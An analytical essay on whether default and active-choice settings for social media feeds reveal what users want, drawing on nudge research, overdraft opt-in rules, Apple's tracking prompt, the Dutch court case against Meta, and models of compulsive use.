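The bottom row groups defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, and Maier and colleagues gave no separate figure for defaults. The corrected average of 0.12 for this group is very uncertain, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

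Critics objected that neither 0.43 nor 0.04 means much. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, complained that the pool mixed very different studies. The largest effect came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when portions were bigger, which is little like the effect of a pre-ticked box. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objected to the correction's assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. With its centre near zero, the curve implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished, although 91% of the observed effects were positive. If most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones, the data could look much the same with far fewer unpublished failures.

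Replication Index also calculated that, under Maier and colleagues' own model, nudges that work in the intended direction still have an average effect of 0.26. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average of the positive part of any distribution is always positive. But it does show that the corrected data are compatible with some nudges having sizeable effects, as Maier and colleagues had said in their letter.

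Of the findings on defaults, the pension result is the least likely to be a product of selective publication, which mostly inflates small, noisy studies and could hardly create a gap of 49 percentage points in a large company's own records. The average of 27 points is less reliable, and it would be rash to apply it to a setting that nobody has tested. Estimating how far defaults decide people's choice of feed requires evidence about feeds.

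### Evidence from feeds and content settings

X, formerly Twitter, opens by default on an algorithmic feed and offers a chronological one on another tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on political attitudes from the summer of 2023. Before it began, they asked active American users which feed they had been using. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 76% said the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

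About a quarter had switched away from the default algorithmic feed, so some people do change the setting. The figure is self-reported, and the sample excluded anyone who used X less than several times a month. Its main limitation is that it covers only one default, so we can't tell whether 70% or 20% would have used the algorithmic feed if X had opened on the chronological one.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that is not personalised. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States about which sort of feed they would prefer. About 38% wanted recommendations based on what they had watched or read before, 18% wanted them based on the choices of similar users, and 19% preferred no personalisation. The remaining 25% didn't know.

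This is weak evidence about how many people would pick a following feed. The questionnaire described the non-personalised option as content "presented randomly", which few people would want. Posts from chosen accounts in time order would surely have done better. But it is also easier to say you would change a setting than to change it. These two flaws bias the result in opposite directions, and the survey doesn't show which is larger. Records of how many Europeans have actually switched would be much better evidence.

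*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 3,500 British adults signed up to an imitation platform called WeConnect. During sign-up, they chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". This was a choice of content rather than ranking, but it too offered two options for what would fill a feed. With neither option ticked in advance, 24% chose reduced content, compared with 15% when "All content types" was already ticked.

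The default therefore moved about one person in ten, even though everyone saw the screen and could override the default with one click. That is well below 27 points, and further below the gap in the pension study. The effect could well be larger on a real platform, where the setting sits in a menu that many people never open. It could also be smaller, because WeConnect's users had nothing at stake and people may give more thought to an account they mean to keep.

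### What a majority on the default feed reveals

Suppose X ran the missing half of the test by making the following feed the default for a random group of similar users, and found that 30% of them used the algorithmic feed. The 30% is invented, but we can use it with the real figure of 76% in a calculation. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed the general method for choices that change with how the options are presented.

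In principle there are four kinds of user. Some would use the algorithmic feed whichever default they had, and some would use the following feed whichever they had. Default-followers take whatever comes. Contrarians do the opposite, and reject each feed because it is the default. When the algorithmic feed is the default, its users are the people who always want it plus the default-followers. When the following feed is the default, the algorithmic feed's users are the people who always want it plus the contrarians:

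always algorithmic + default-followers = 76%

always algorithmic + contrarians = 30%

There are too many unknowns to solve for, so the method usually assumes that there are no contrarians (people who choose against the default, whichever feed it is). Under that assumption, 30% always want the algorithmic feed, 76 − 30 = 46% follow the default, and the remaining 24% always want the following feed.

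| Kind of user | Algorithmic feed is the default | Following feed is the default | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always algorithmic | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 30% |
| Always following | Following | Following | 24% |
| Default-follower | Algorithmic | Following | 46% |
| Contrarian | Following | Algorithmic | 0% (assumed) |

People who make the same choice under both defaults reveal a preference, because the default can't have produced that choice. In this example, they make up 54% of users, and 30 out of those 54, or about 56%, prefer the algorithmic feed. That is a much smaller majority than the 76% who use it when it is the default. The other 46% of users would use whichever feed the company made the default, so their choice doesn't reveal a preference. They make up about three in five of the people on the algorithmic feed when it is the default, but neither a platform nor a critic could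 honestly cite them as evidence that users want to stay on it or leave.

The assumption about contrarians may be wrong, because people who distrust a platform may reject whichever feed it sets as the default. If 5% of users were contrarians, the always-algorithmic group would shrink to 25% and the always-following group to 19%, while default-followers would grow to 51%. Among people with a revealed preference, the share who prefer the algorithmic feed would hardly change, at about 57%, but these people would make up only 44% of all users.

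The share of all users who would prefer the algorithmic feed could be anything from 30% to 76%, depending on what default-followers would prefer if they thought about it. If q is the proportion of default-followers who would prefer the algorithmic feed, the share of all users is 30 + 46q per cent, which is a majority only if q is above about 43%. If default-followers would divide in the same way as everyone else, the share would be about 56%, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

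A small experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein shows how far default-followers can differ from people with a revealed preference. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some were told that residents were not donors unless they signed up, some that residents were donors unless they declined, and some had to choose with no default. The proportions who agreed to donate were 42%, 82% and 79%. By the reasoning above, 42% would donate under either default, 18% would refuse under either, and 40% followed the default. Among those with a revealed preference, 70% favoured donating. But for 79% to agree when there was no default, about 37 of the 79 points must have come from default-followers, which means over 90% of them agreed. Default-followers therefore seem to have been keener on donating than people with a revealed preference, although the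 choice was hypothetical and the numbers are rough, with only about fifty people in each version.

On social media, people who stay on the default could differ from other users in either direction. In the six-country survey, people who knew more about how platforms select posts were more likely to reject personalisation. If default-followers tend to be people who have never noticed that software ranks their feed, some might leave the default once they found out. But many may never have looked for another feed because they were content with theirs. The pension study is another reason not to treat default-followers as a random sample of the population. The employees most likely to be on the exact default belonged to the groups that had been least likely to join when they had to sign up themselves, such as the young and the low-paid.

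Some people who keep the default may have no preference between feeds. In the six-country survey, a quarter of respondents couldn't say which kind of feed they wanted, even when shown the options. They may not form a preference until they have tried them.

### What an active choice settles

Active choice requires users who would otherwise keep the default to answer. If one of them then picks the recommended feed, inertia can't explain the choice, and the platform doesn't have to guess what her silence means. Active choice also avoids a serious fault of both opt-in and opt-out, under which whoever sets the default decides the outcome for nearly half the users in the worked example.

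A notification loses these merits if people can swipe it away, but requiring everyone to answer also has drawbacks. When Virginia required residents to state whether they would be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A form offering only "yes" and "no" would have recorded those people as having decided. Some clicks on a feed notification will also be guesses, and the platform will not be able to tell them apart from Kerry's in its records.

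Removing the default doesn't make the presentation neutral either, because somebody still has to decide how much to explain, and that affects what people choose. In the Ofcom experiment, only five people in the group with nothing ticked in advance clicked "Learn more" to see what "sensitive content" meant. When the researchers put examples on the screen, the proportion choosing reduced content rose from 24% to 29%. Neither is the true figure, though the second may deserve more weight because people had a better idea of what they were choosing. But vivid examples can also alarm people, and Shakhina and colleagues suggest that this might explain part of the rise.

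Even when existing users are asked to make an active choice, they can still be influenced by the setting they already have. Kerry had used a recommended feed for years before the notification arrived, so turning it off meant giving up things she would miss. A newcomer with the same tastes and the same screen might choose differently. A regulator could estimate the effect of habit by comparing the answers of new and existing users, although people who join a platform late probably differ from early users in other ways too.

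People tend to keep the setting they first choose. Participants in the Ofcom experiment scrolled through 24 posts and could then change their setting with one click. Among those who had seen no pre-ticked box, 87% kept their first choice. Shakhina and colleagues had expected more changes among people who saw the pre-ticked box, since some of them might have ended up with a setting they didn't want, but found no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the default mainly influenced people who didn't much mind which setting they had. A few minutes on an imitation platform may also have given people too little reason to reconsider, or they may have stayed with their setting out of the same inertia that led them to accept the default. Half of those who kept their setting said it was the right one for them, but people often say that about a choice they have just made.

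An active choice therefore turns into a default that the user has set. If Kerry says yes in the first month of the scheme, the app will probably still be acting on that yes three years later, after many changes to the ranking. By then, the fact that she hasn't changed the setting will be little better evidence of what she wants than it was before anyone asked her. Asking her again every year or so would give her answer more weight, but it would also add another pop-up to dismiss, and she is likely to give it less thought the more often she sees it.

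## Can a protective default survive a platform that opposes it?

In the pension study, the employer, the fund managers and most of the employees stood to gain if people stayed on the default, so nobody tried to talk them out of it. A platform would oppose a law that started everyone on a following feed, because it would lose viewing time. Unless the law provided otherwise, the platform would also design the screen on which people could switch. Such a default is likely to be slippery, meaning that people leave it in large numbers because a firm that benefits when they leave makes leaving easy or attractive.

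The term comes from the legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose *When Nudges Fail* (2013) starts from the usual reasons people keep defaults, such as the effort of switching and attachment to what they already have. The strength of these reasons depends on how people opt out and how the alternative is presented. A firm that controls both can weaken their effect or even reverse it. It will also try hardest to switch the customers who bring in the most money. They may be the people the regulator most wanted to protect, so a default can fail even if most people keep it.

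### The overdraft rule

Willis's main example is a rule about American bank accounts. When someone pays by debit card without enough money in the account, the bank can decline the payment at no charge, or let it through and charge a fee, which averaged $27 before the rule. In 2009 Americans paid an estimated $20 billion in fees for overdrafts on debit cards and at cash machines. At banks that a federal agency studied in 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of overdraft fees of all kinds.

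In the summer of 2010, new federal rules barred banks from charging for debit card and cash machine overdrafts unless the customer had opted in. The regulators cited research on automatic enrolment in pensions, and they hoped that people who often overdrew would stay on the default and stop paying. CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, gives opt-in rates from a group of large banks:

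| Accounts | Average | Two highest banks | Two lowest banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, end of 2011 | 16% | 25% | 7% |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 22% | 45% | 13% |
| Accounts with more than ten overdrafts or bounced payments in early 2010 | 45% | 66% | 16% |

About five accounts in six stayed on the default (top row), but this overstates its success, because people who never overdraw pay no fees under either setting. Among the heaviest overdrafters, 45% had opted in by the end of 2010, months after the rule took effect, compared with 11% of those who hadn't overdrawn.

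Willis describes how banks achieved this, mostly within the letter of the law. They posted reply-paid cards with a single box to tick, let customers agree by pressing a button at a cash machine, and had staff approach people there. They began asking before the rule took effect, so they could present opting in as keeping things as they were. One leaflet urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED". People who declined kept getting the sales pitch, and in one survey almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty per cent said they wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed.

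New customers often had to tick yes or no to open an account, which the regulators allowed. This active choice probably explains why new accounts had higher opt-in rates than old ones. The CFPB points out that bank staff could get an answer from a new customer in person, whereas an existing customer who ignored the letters stayed on the default. The Australian notification would put existing users in much the same position as those new customers.

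In a 2012 survey that Willis cites, over half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year believed they had never opted in. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overdraft Does Not Meet the Needs of Most Consumers* (2017) reported that nearly 70% of people who had paid one didn't know they could have had the payment declined without a fee. Some people had presumably opted in and forgotten, but a forgotten tick in a box hardly shows that they had considered and accepted several hundred dollars in fees.

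The Bureau later sued TCF, a Midwestern bank, over how it got customers to opt in. It alleged that TCF had estimated the rule put $182 million of yearly revenue at risk, and that the bank's own tests showed more customers opted in when they were told less. Asking new customers to opt in alongside the compulsory account terms more than doubled the opt-in rate. Staff also phoned existing customers and asked whether they wanted their card to "continue to work as it does today". By mid-2014, about 66% of TCF's customers had opted in, more than three times the rate at other banks. TCF settled these allegations and agreed to pay $25 million in restitution, according to CFPB's *TCF National Bank*.

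Banks say that people opt in because they want overdraft coverage. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, reports that fewer than 10% of frequent overdrafters would be willing to forgo the transaction. Yet in the 2012 survey, over half of very frequent overdrafters said they would rather have the payment declined than pay a $35 fee. The answers evidently depend on how the question is worded. Still, heavy overdrafters have the most use for the coverage, so we would expect them to opt in at higher rates even if every bank had asked fairly.

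The differences between banks are harder to explain by preference. Heavy overdrafters were four times as likely to opt in at the two banks with the highest opt-in rates as at the two with the lowest. Customers differ between banks, but it would be surprising if their demand for much the same product differed that much. The CFPB leaves open how much of the difference was due to marketing rather than preference. Willis also grants that showing how banks got people to leave the default doesn't show who would have been better off keeping it.

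### Four conditions, applied to feeds

Willis identifies four conditions under which a default becomes slippery: a firm opposes it strongly enough to spend money undermining it, the firm can reach people when they are able to switch, people find the decision confusing, and they lack clear preferences. The last two also make ordinary defaults stronger, because people who are confused and undecided will follow whoever is guiding them, whether that is a regulator or a bank.

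A credit card rule shows how much the first condition matters. Card issuers also needed customers to opt in before charging them for exceeding their credit limit. But the same reform effectively capped the fees at $35 a month, and most issuers decided they weren't worth pursuing. The default survived because the cap had removed most of the incentive to undermine it. Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to work when firms have the motive and means to move people out of it, unless other rules restrict what those firms may do.

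An engagement-optimised feed easily meets the first two conditions, because the company has the motive and can reach people every time they open the app, far more often than a bank can. It is less clear whether a feed meets the others. A quarter of people in the six-country survey couldn't say which kind of feed they wanted, but two feeds are much easier to compare than two overdraft arrangements because the difference is immediately visible on the screen. A feed default might therefore be less slippery than the overdraft one if people get a fair look at both feeds.

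### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt that Apple had largely written. Until then, apps could track a user this way unless the user found a setting and turned it on. Many of the companies with apps on the iPhone wanted to keep the old default.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect with data on billions of advert placements. The share of American iPhone adverts shown to trackable users fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, the share stayed at about 94%. Across 19 countries, the share on Apple devices fell by an average of about 46 percentage points.

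Their figures for the last day of the study show how few people had to say no for tracking to collapse. On 31 March 2022, adults accounted for 93% of American iPhone traffic. Of that adult traffic, 54% came from people who hadn't already blocked all such requests in their phone's settings. Apps had asked 93% of these for permission, and 36% of those asked had agreed:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

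The opt-in rate was 36% among people who answered but only 17% of all traffic. Both figures are shares of advert placements, so they give more weight to people who see a lot of adverts. CMOtech UK reports higher rates, of just under 51% for France and 47% for Germany, from AppsFlyer, a company that sells advertising measurement. Anyone who quotes an opt-in rate for feeds will have to say whether it includes the people who never answered.

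Apps had the same motive as the banks and equally good access to their users, but Apple controlled the prompt. An app could choose when to ask and could write a line explaining why it wanted the data. Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues point out in *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* that developers could use even that line to mislead people into agreeing. But apps couldn't hide the option to refuse or make refusing take longer, and they couldn't show the prompt again once a user had refused.

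But Apple sells advertising too, and regulators have found that it favoured itself. The French competition authority fined it €150 million. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* reports that people could refuse tracking in one step but had to confirm consent a second time, while Apple asked only once about its own data collection. Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the German regulator also found that Apple's own apps got more favourable prompts than other companies' apps.

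Apple agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" in Germany. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a commentator who noticed that Apple put the refusal at the top of the prompt for other companies' tracking and at the bottom of the prompt for its own adverts. Users may not benefit from the changes, since *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026) predicts that the new requests will be longer and more complicated.

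The 64% who refused were therefore answering a prompt that favoured refusal, just as TCF's customers were answering a script that allegedly favoured agreement. Neither figure is a neutral measure of what people want. Apple changed the default and introduced the prompt together, so we also can't tell from the fall in tracking how much the wording mattered. To measure that, we need experiments that change the screen but keep the offer the same.

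### What buttons and wording can do

Kraft and colleagues summarise two such experiments on cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to a website to accept tracking. Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the position, wording and choices of a banner on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors. Among those who responded to the banner, between 67% and 83% accepted. The share who responded varied much more, from 4% to 42%, depending on the banner's position. If 83% of those who respond accept, about 35% of all visitors have agreed when 42% respond, but only about 3% have when 4% respond.

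Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed eight banner designs to 40 Americans. Overall, people consented 55% of the time, but the rate was 77% for banners without a button to refuse immediately. The sample was small, although each person saw several designs. The result is what one would expect if people want to get rid of the banner and read the page.

Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. In the best-known experiment on them, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered a large sample of American adults a dubious data protection plan. With plain buttons to accept or decline, about 11% accepted. A mild version labelled acceptance as recommended and replaced the decline button with "Other options", and about 26% accepted. A more aggressive version made people who tried to decline go through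 several more screens, and about 42% accepted. Raising the price had little effect on how many people took the plan.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one provoked little resentment and worked better on people with less education. A platform that cared about its reputation would therefore do best with mild pressure, which users are less likely to notice and regulators would find harder to object to. But the plan was a poor product that few people wanted, so the effects might be smaller for a feed that many people already like.

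### A setting that would not stay set

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language. If a platform offers several ranking options, it must also let users switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). None of the three articles makes that option the default.

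Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it and keeping it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued their owner, Meta, in September 2025, before the parliamentary elections on 29 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the group's complaints that the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved between sections, and that the unprofiled feed had fewer functions. The banks had at least needed a customer to tick a box or press a button, whereas Meta's apps undid a choice the user had already made.

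On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. It found that moving between sections of an app could not count as a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". Meta had two weeks to preserve users' choice of feed when they changed sections or closed the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the home pages and video sections where it was hard to find. The penalty for delay was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Golunova (2025), in a legal summary of the ruling, uses "default" in the Australian government's sense, meaning the feed that opens each time. Under the ruling, a Dutch user who never changed the setting would still get the profiled feed.

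Meta argued that any order should lapse after the elections, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri considers these arguments inconsistent and takes them as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That may be too harsh, since lawyers often argue in the alternative. Meta asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026, and on the day before the elections the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) granted one until 31 December. The estimate was certainly too long, since Meta reported that it had made the changes on 6 January, about three months after the ruling. That was still too late for the voters whose access to information had made the case urgent.

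About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because, Meta said, it was still fixing bugs. By then Meta had dropped its challenge in this appeal to the finding that it had broken the Act, though it said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the cap on the penalty to €10 million, but left the daily amount unchanged. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million. Meta's worldwide revenue exceeds €10 million an hour, so the threat of further court orders probably matters more to it than the money.

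The appeal court didn't accept all of Bits of Freedom's complaints. In some places users reach the other feed through a small downward arrow next to the words "For You", and the group argued that many people wouldn't realise the arrow leads there. The court thought people know what such an arrow means. It may be right, but a test in which users tried to find the other feed would have been better evidence than the judges' impression.

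Checking compliance was also difficult. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing the apps. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different users different versions of a screen to see which worked best, so testers couldn't tell whether an odd result was a bug, an experiment or a breach. By late August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, but the two sides still disagreed about whether it had done so on time. Meta's further appeal was before the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

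Research has also found gaps in what platforms disclose under these duties. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026), a doctoral thesis on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, notes that Facebook's page on the main factors behind its notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, hasn't said in detail what an adequate control would look like. Meta can therefore keep the older design outside the Netherlands unless the Commission or another court intervenes.

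### When refusing costs something

So far, refusing has taken only time and patience. In November 2023 Meta began asking its European users either to let it use their data for personalised adverts or to pay for a version without adverts, from €9.99 a month. This "consent or pay" model applied to advertising, not the feed, but a platform could charge for a following feed in the same way.

Meta had a serious argument for the model. In July 2023 the EU's highest court had said that people who refuse this use of their data must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A service funded by advertising has to cover its costs, and many newspapers also ask readers to consent or pay. But in April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded that large platforms offering only these two options would usually fail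 to get valid consent. It urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive adverts.

A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the largest technology companies. The Act requires them to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who refuse consent, and the Commission found that Meta hadn't done so. By then Meta had added a free version with less personalised adverts, and in December 2025 the Commission announced that the company would give users a new choice from January 2026.

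A price also makes consent harder to interpret. Someone who chose the free version may have been happy with personalised adverts, or may have disliked them but not enough to pay €9.99 a month to avoid them. Even if 95% of users had consented, almost all of them could still have preferred not to be tracked.

Even without charging a fee, a platform can discourage people from refusing profiling by making the alternative worse. Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's feed without profiling lacked essential functions, but the courts never decided the point because the group hadn't attached a claim to it. People may leave a feed of accounts they follow because it loads slowly or lacks a message button, rather than because of how it ranks posts.

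### Reading a high opt-in rate

Suppose a law made a feed of followed accounts the default, and within a year 80% of a platform's users had opted in to recommendations. The company would say that the recommended feed is better. Someone who follows forty accounts that rarely post will run out of new posts in a few minutes, and may have been bored from the first day. A default is supposed to let people leave if they know what they want, so on this account the law would be working as intended.

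That may well be true, but the 80% wouldn't be evidence of it if the platform had designed the screen. TCF's alleged tests and the experiment on dark patterns both more than doubled the rate of agreement without improving the offer. The figure would be more convincing if the screen had discouraged agreement. Among iPhone users whom apps asked for permission to track them, 36% agreed, even though the prompt discouraged tracking. That is better evidence of real willingness than the 66% at TCF, although it leaves out everyone who had already blocked such requests.

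Repetition alone could produce a high rate. Imagine that everyone starts on the following feed, and that the platform asks those who remain on it once a month whether they would like recommendations. It never asks the others whether they would like to go back. If each request has a 10% chance of getting a yes, the share who have opted in after a year is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

although nine out of ten people refuse each time they are asked. Real users differ, and some would refuse for ever, so the total would probably be lower. But a company that reported only the 72% would be hiding most of what its users had told it. The rate at the first request, and the number of requests before each yes, would be far more informative.

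An experiment could separate the two explanations. The platform would keep both feeds the same but randomly assign users to see either its own choice screen or one written by the regulator. If 80% opted in on the platform's screen and 76% on the regulator's, design would explain little of the result. If only 45% opted in on the regulator's screen, the company could no longer cite the 80% as proof that its feed is better. Another group could be offered a following feed with every function of the recommended one, to test whether people reject the following feed for its ranking or for its missing functions. A further group could spend a few weeks on each feed before choosing, which would make them less likely to guess. A month later, researchers could ask everyone which feed they had and whether they remembered choosing it. Most of the overdraft customers who paid fees would not have remembered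 making their choice.

Platforms could already run most of these tests. Meta was showing different versions of its screens to different Dutch users. Outsiders know much less. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to help measure how often people use these controls, including the switch to a feed without profiling. A company that believes people leave the feed of accounts they follow because they like it less could publish the results of its own tests, including those for the screens on which fewer people said yes.

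## Do people who choose the engaging feed want what it gives them?

Suppose most people choose the recommended feed even when the regulator has written the choice screen in plain language, and then use it for two hours a day. A platform would conclude that they want it. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that a person wants whatever she chooses when she could have chosen something else. An engagement-optimised feed depends on the same idea, since it treats each minute watched as a sign that the viewer wanted the video.

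*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a user who wants one thing and does another. It starts from an example like that of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will take it away. Someone who buys the same bread every week presumably likes it, but it is less clear what to conclude about the guest.

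### Two systems in one user

In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to whatever is on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If the item doesn't appeal, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for the fact that system 1 will make some of the later decisions. Four quantities determine what happens:

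- v, the value of an average item to system 2 while it is still interested
- q, the "span", or the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue
- p, the "moreishness", or the probability that an item hooks system 1
- W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time

A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, and the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 may carry on, for p/(1 − p) further items on average. These bring system 2 nothing and cost W each. So

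value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Raising p makes the session longer and less valuable. To see by how much, suppose that Kerry watches one-minute videos, that an average video is worth 3 to her while she is interested, and that a minute of anything else is worth 1. With q at 0.8 she wants five videos on average, worth (3 − 1) × 5 = 10. The rest depends on moreishness:

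| Moreishness (p) | Videos she wants | Videos past that point | Total length | Value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 11.5 | 16.5 | −1.5, so she stays away |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her sessions more than double in length but lose eight-ninths of their value. She keeps coming back because a session worth 1 is still better than none. If the platform measured only time spent, its results would look very good until p passed about 0.91, when she would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they suggest it explains why people who announce they are deleting an account have often been among the platform's heaviest users.

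The platform in this model aims to make users happy but can measure only how long they stay. A session may be long because the user is interested or because she is hooked, so even a company with no advertisers could mistake a hooked user for an interested one.

Moreishness is not always bad, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If the value of a video in the example rose steadily from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, Kerry would do best with p at about 0.55, where a session would be worth about 11.5. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide to value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When more engaging content gives the user less value, either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short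 video could.

The model also gives a reason to let people choose their feed. Suppose a session on the following feed is worth 4 to Kerry. She would then leave the recommended feed once its sessions were worth less than 4, which happens when p passes about 0.86, well before she would quit the app. A decent alternative one tap away therefore limits how moreish a platform can make its main feed before users switch. But this works only if she can foresee how long she will stay, which is an assumption of the model.

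### Paying for a lock on one's own phone

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that measured how far people's use departs from their own plans. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The app let a randomly chosen group set daily limits, which took effect the next day. Most of the group could not override a limit on the spot. Although they weren't paid to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with people who couldn't set limits. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks.

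Someone who always did what she had planned would have no reason to pay for a lock on her own phone. The payments are therefore evidence that people experience a conflict like the one in the two-system model and are aware of it.

The researchers also paid some randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the payments, 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Social media use therefore seems to be habit-forming, so unplanned use one day makes unplanned use the next day more likely.

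Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. The 48 minutes is more than twice the measured effect of the limits. The difference arises because the model extends habits into the long run, which depends on assumptions such as that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger figures. Even so, the 31% is an estimate that builds on the measured 16%.

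Neither figure measures the share of use that recommender systems cause, because the experiment never changed how any app ranked its posts, and the total includes web browsing and messages from friends. People can also check a chronological feed compulsively. But short videos have spread widely since 2020 and may well be harder to put down than the posts these participants saw.

People also differ widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants had volunteered for a study of screen time, and reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimated problem larger.

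People can overuse a platform and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of users' yearly benefit from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The gains in well-being from cutting back were also modest. People the researchers paid to use the apps less reported better concentration, but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. Most users seem to be in the upper rows of the table, where the session is longer than they would like but still well worth having.

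### What people say they want to see

Users can spend as long as they planned on a feed and still see posts they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed the two sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like them.

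Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, but users liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations on average. They liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it favoured were much angrier and more hostile to the other side.

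These ratings can't detect overuse because they measure something like v in the model, the value of an item, and not p. Someone could want to see all ten tweets and still not want to spend an hour on tweets like them. The small advantage for engagement ranking is therefore compatible with the lost time that Allcott and colleagues found.

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by people's answers, picking the ten that each person most wanted from about twenty. This feed was happier and less angry than the engagement ranking. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement ranking, so people's considered wishes can evidently be partisan too. The exercise is weak evidence of what a platform could do with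 millions of tweets, because it had only about twenty per person to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of those.

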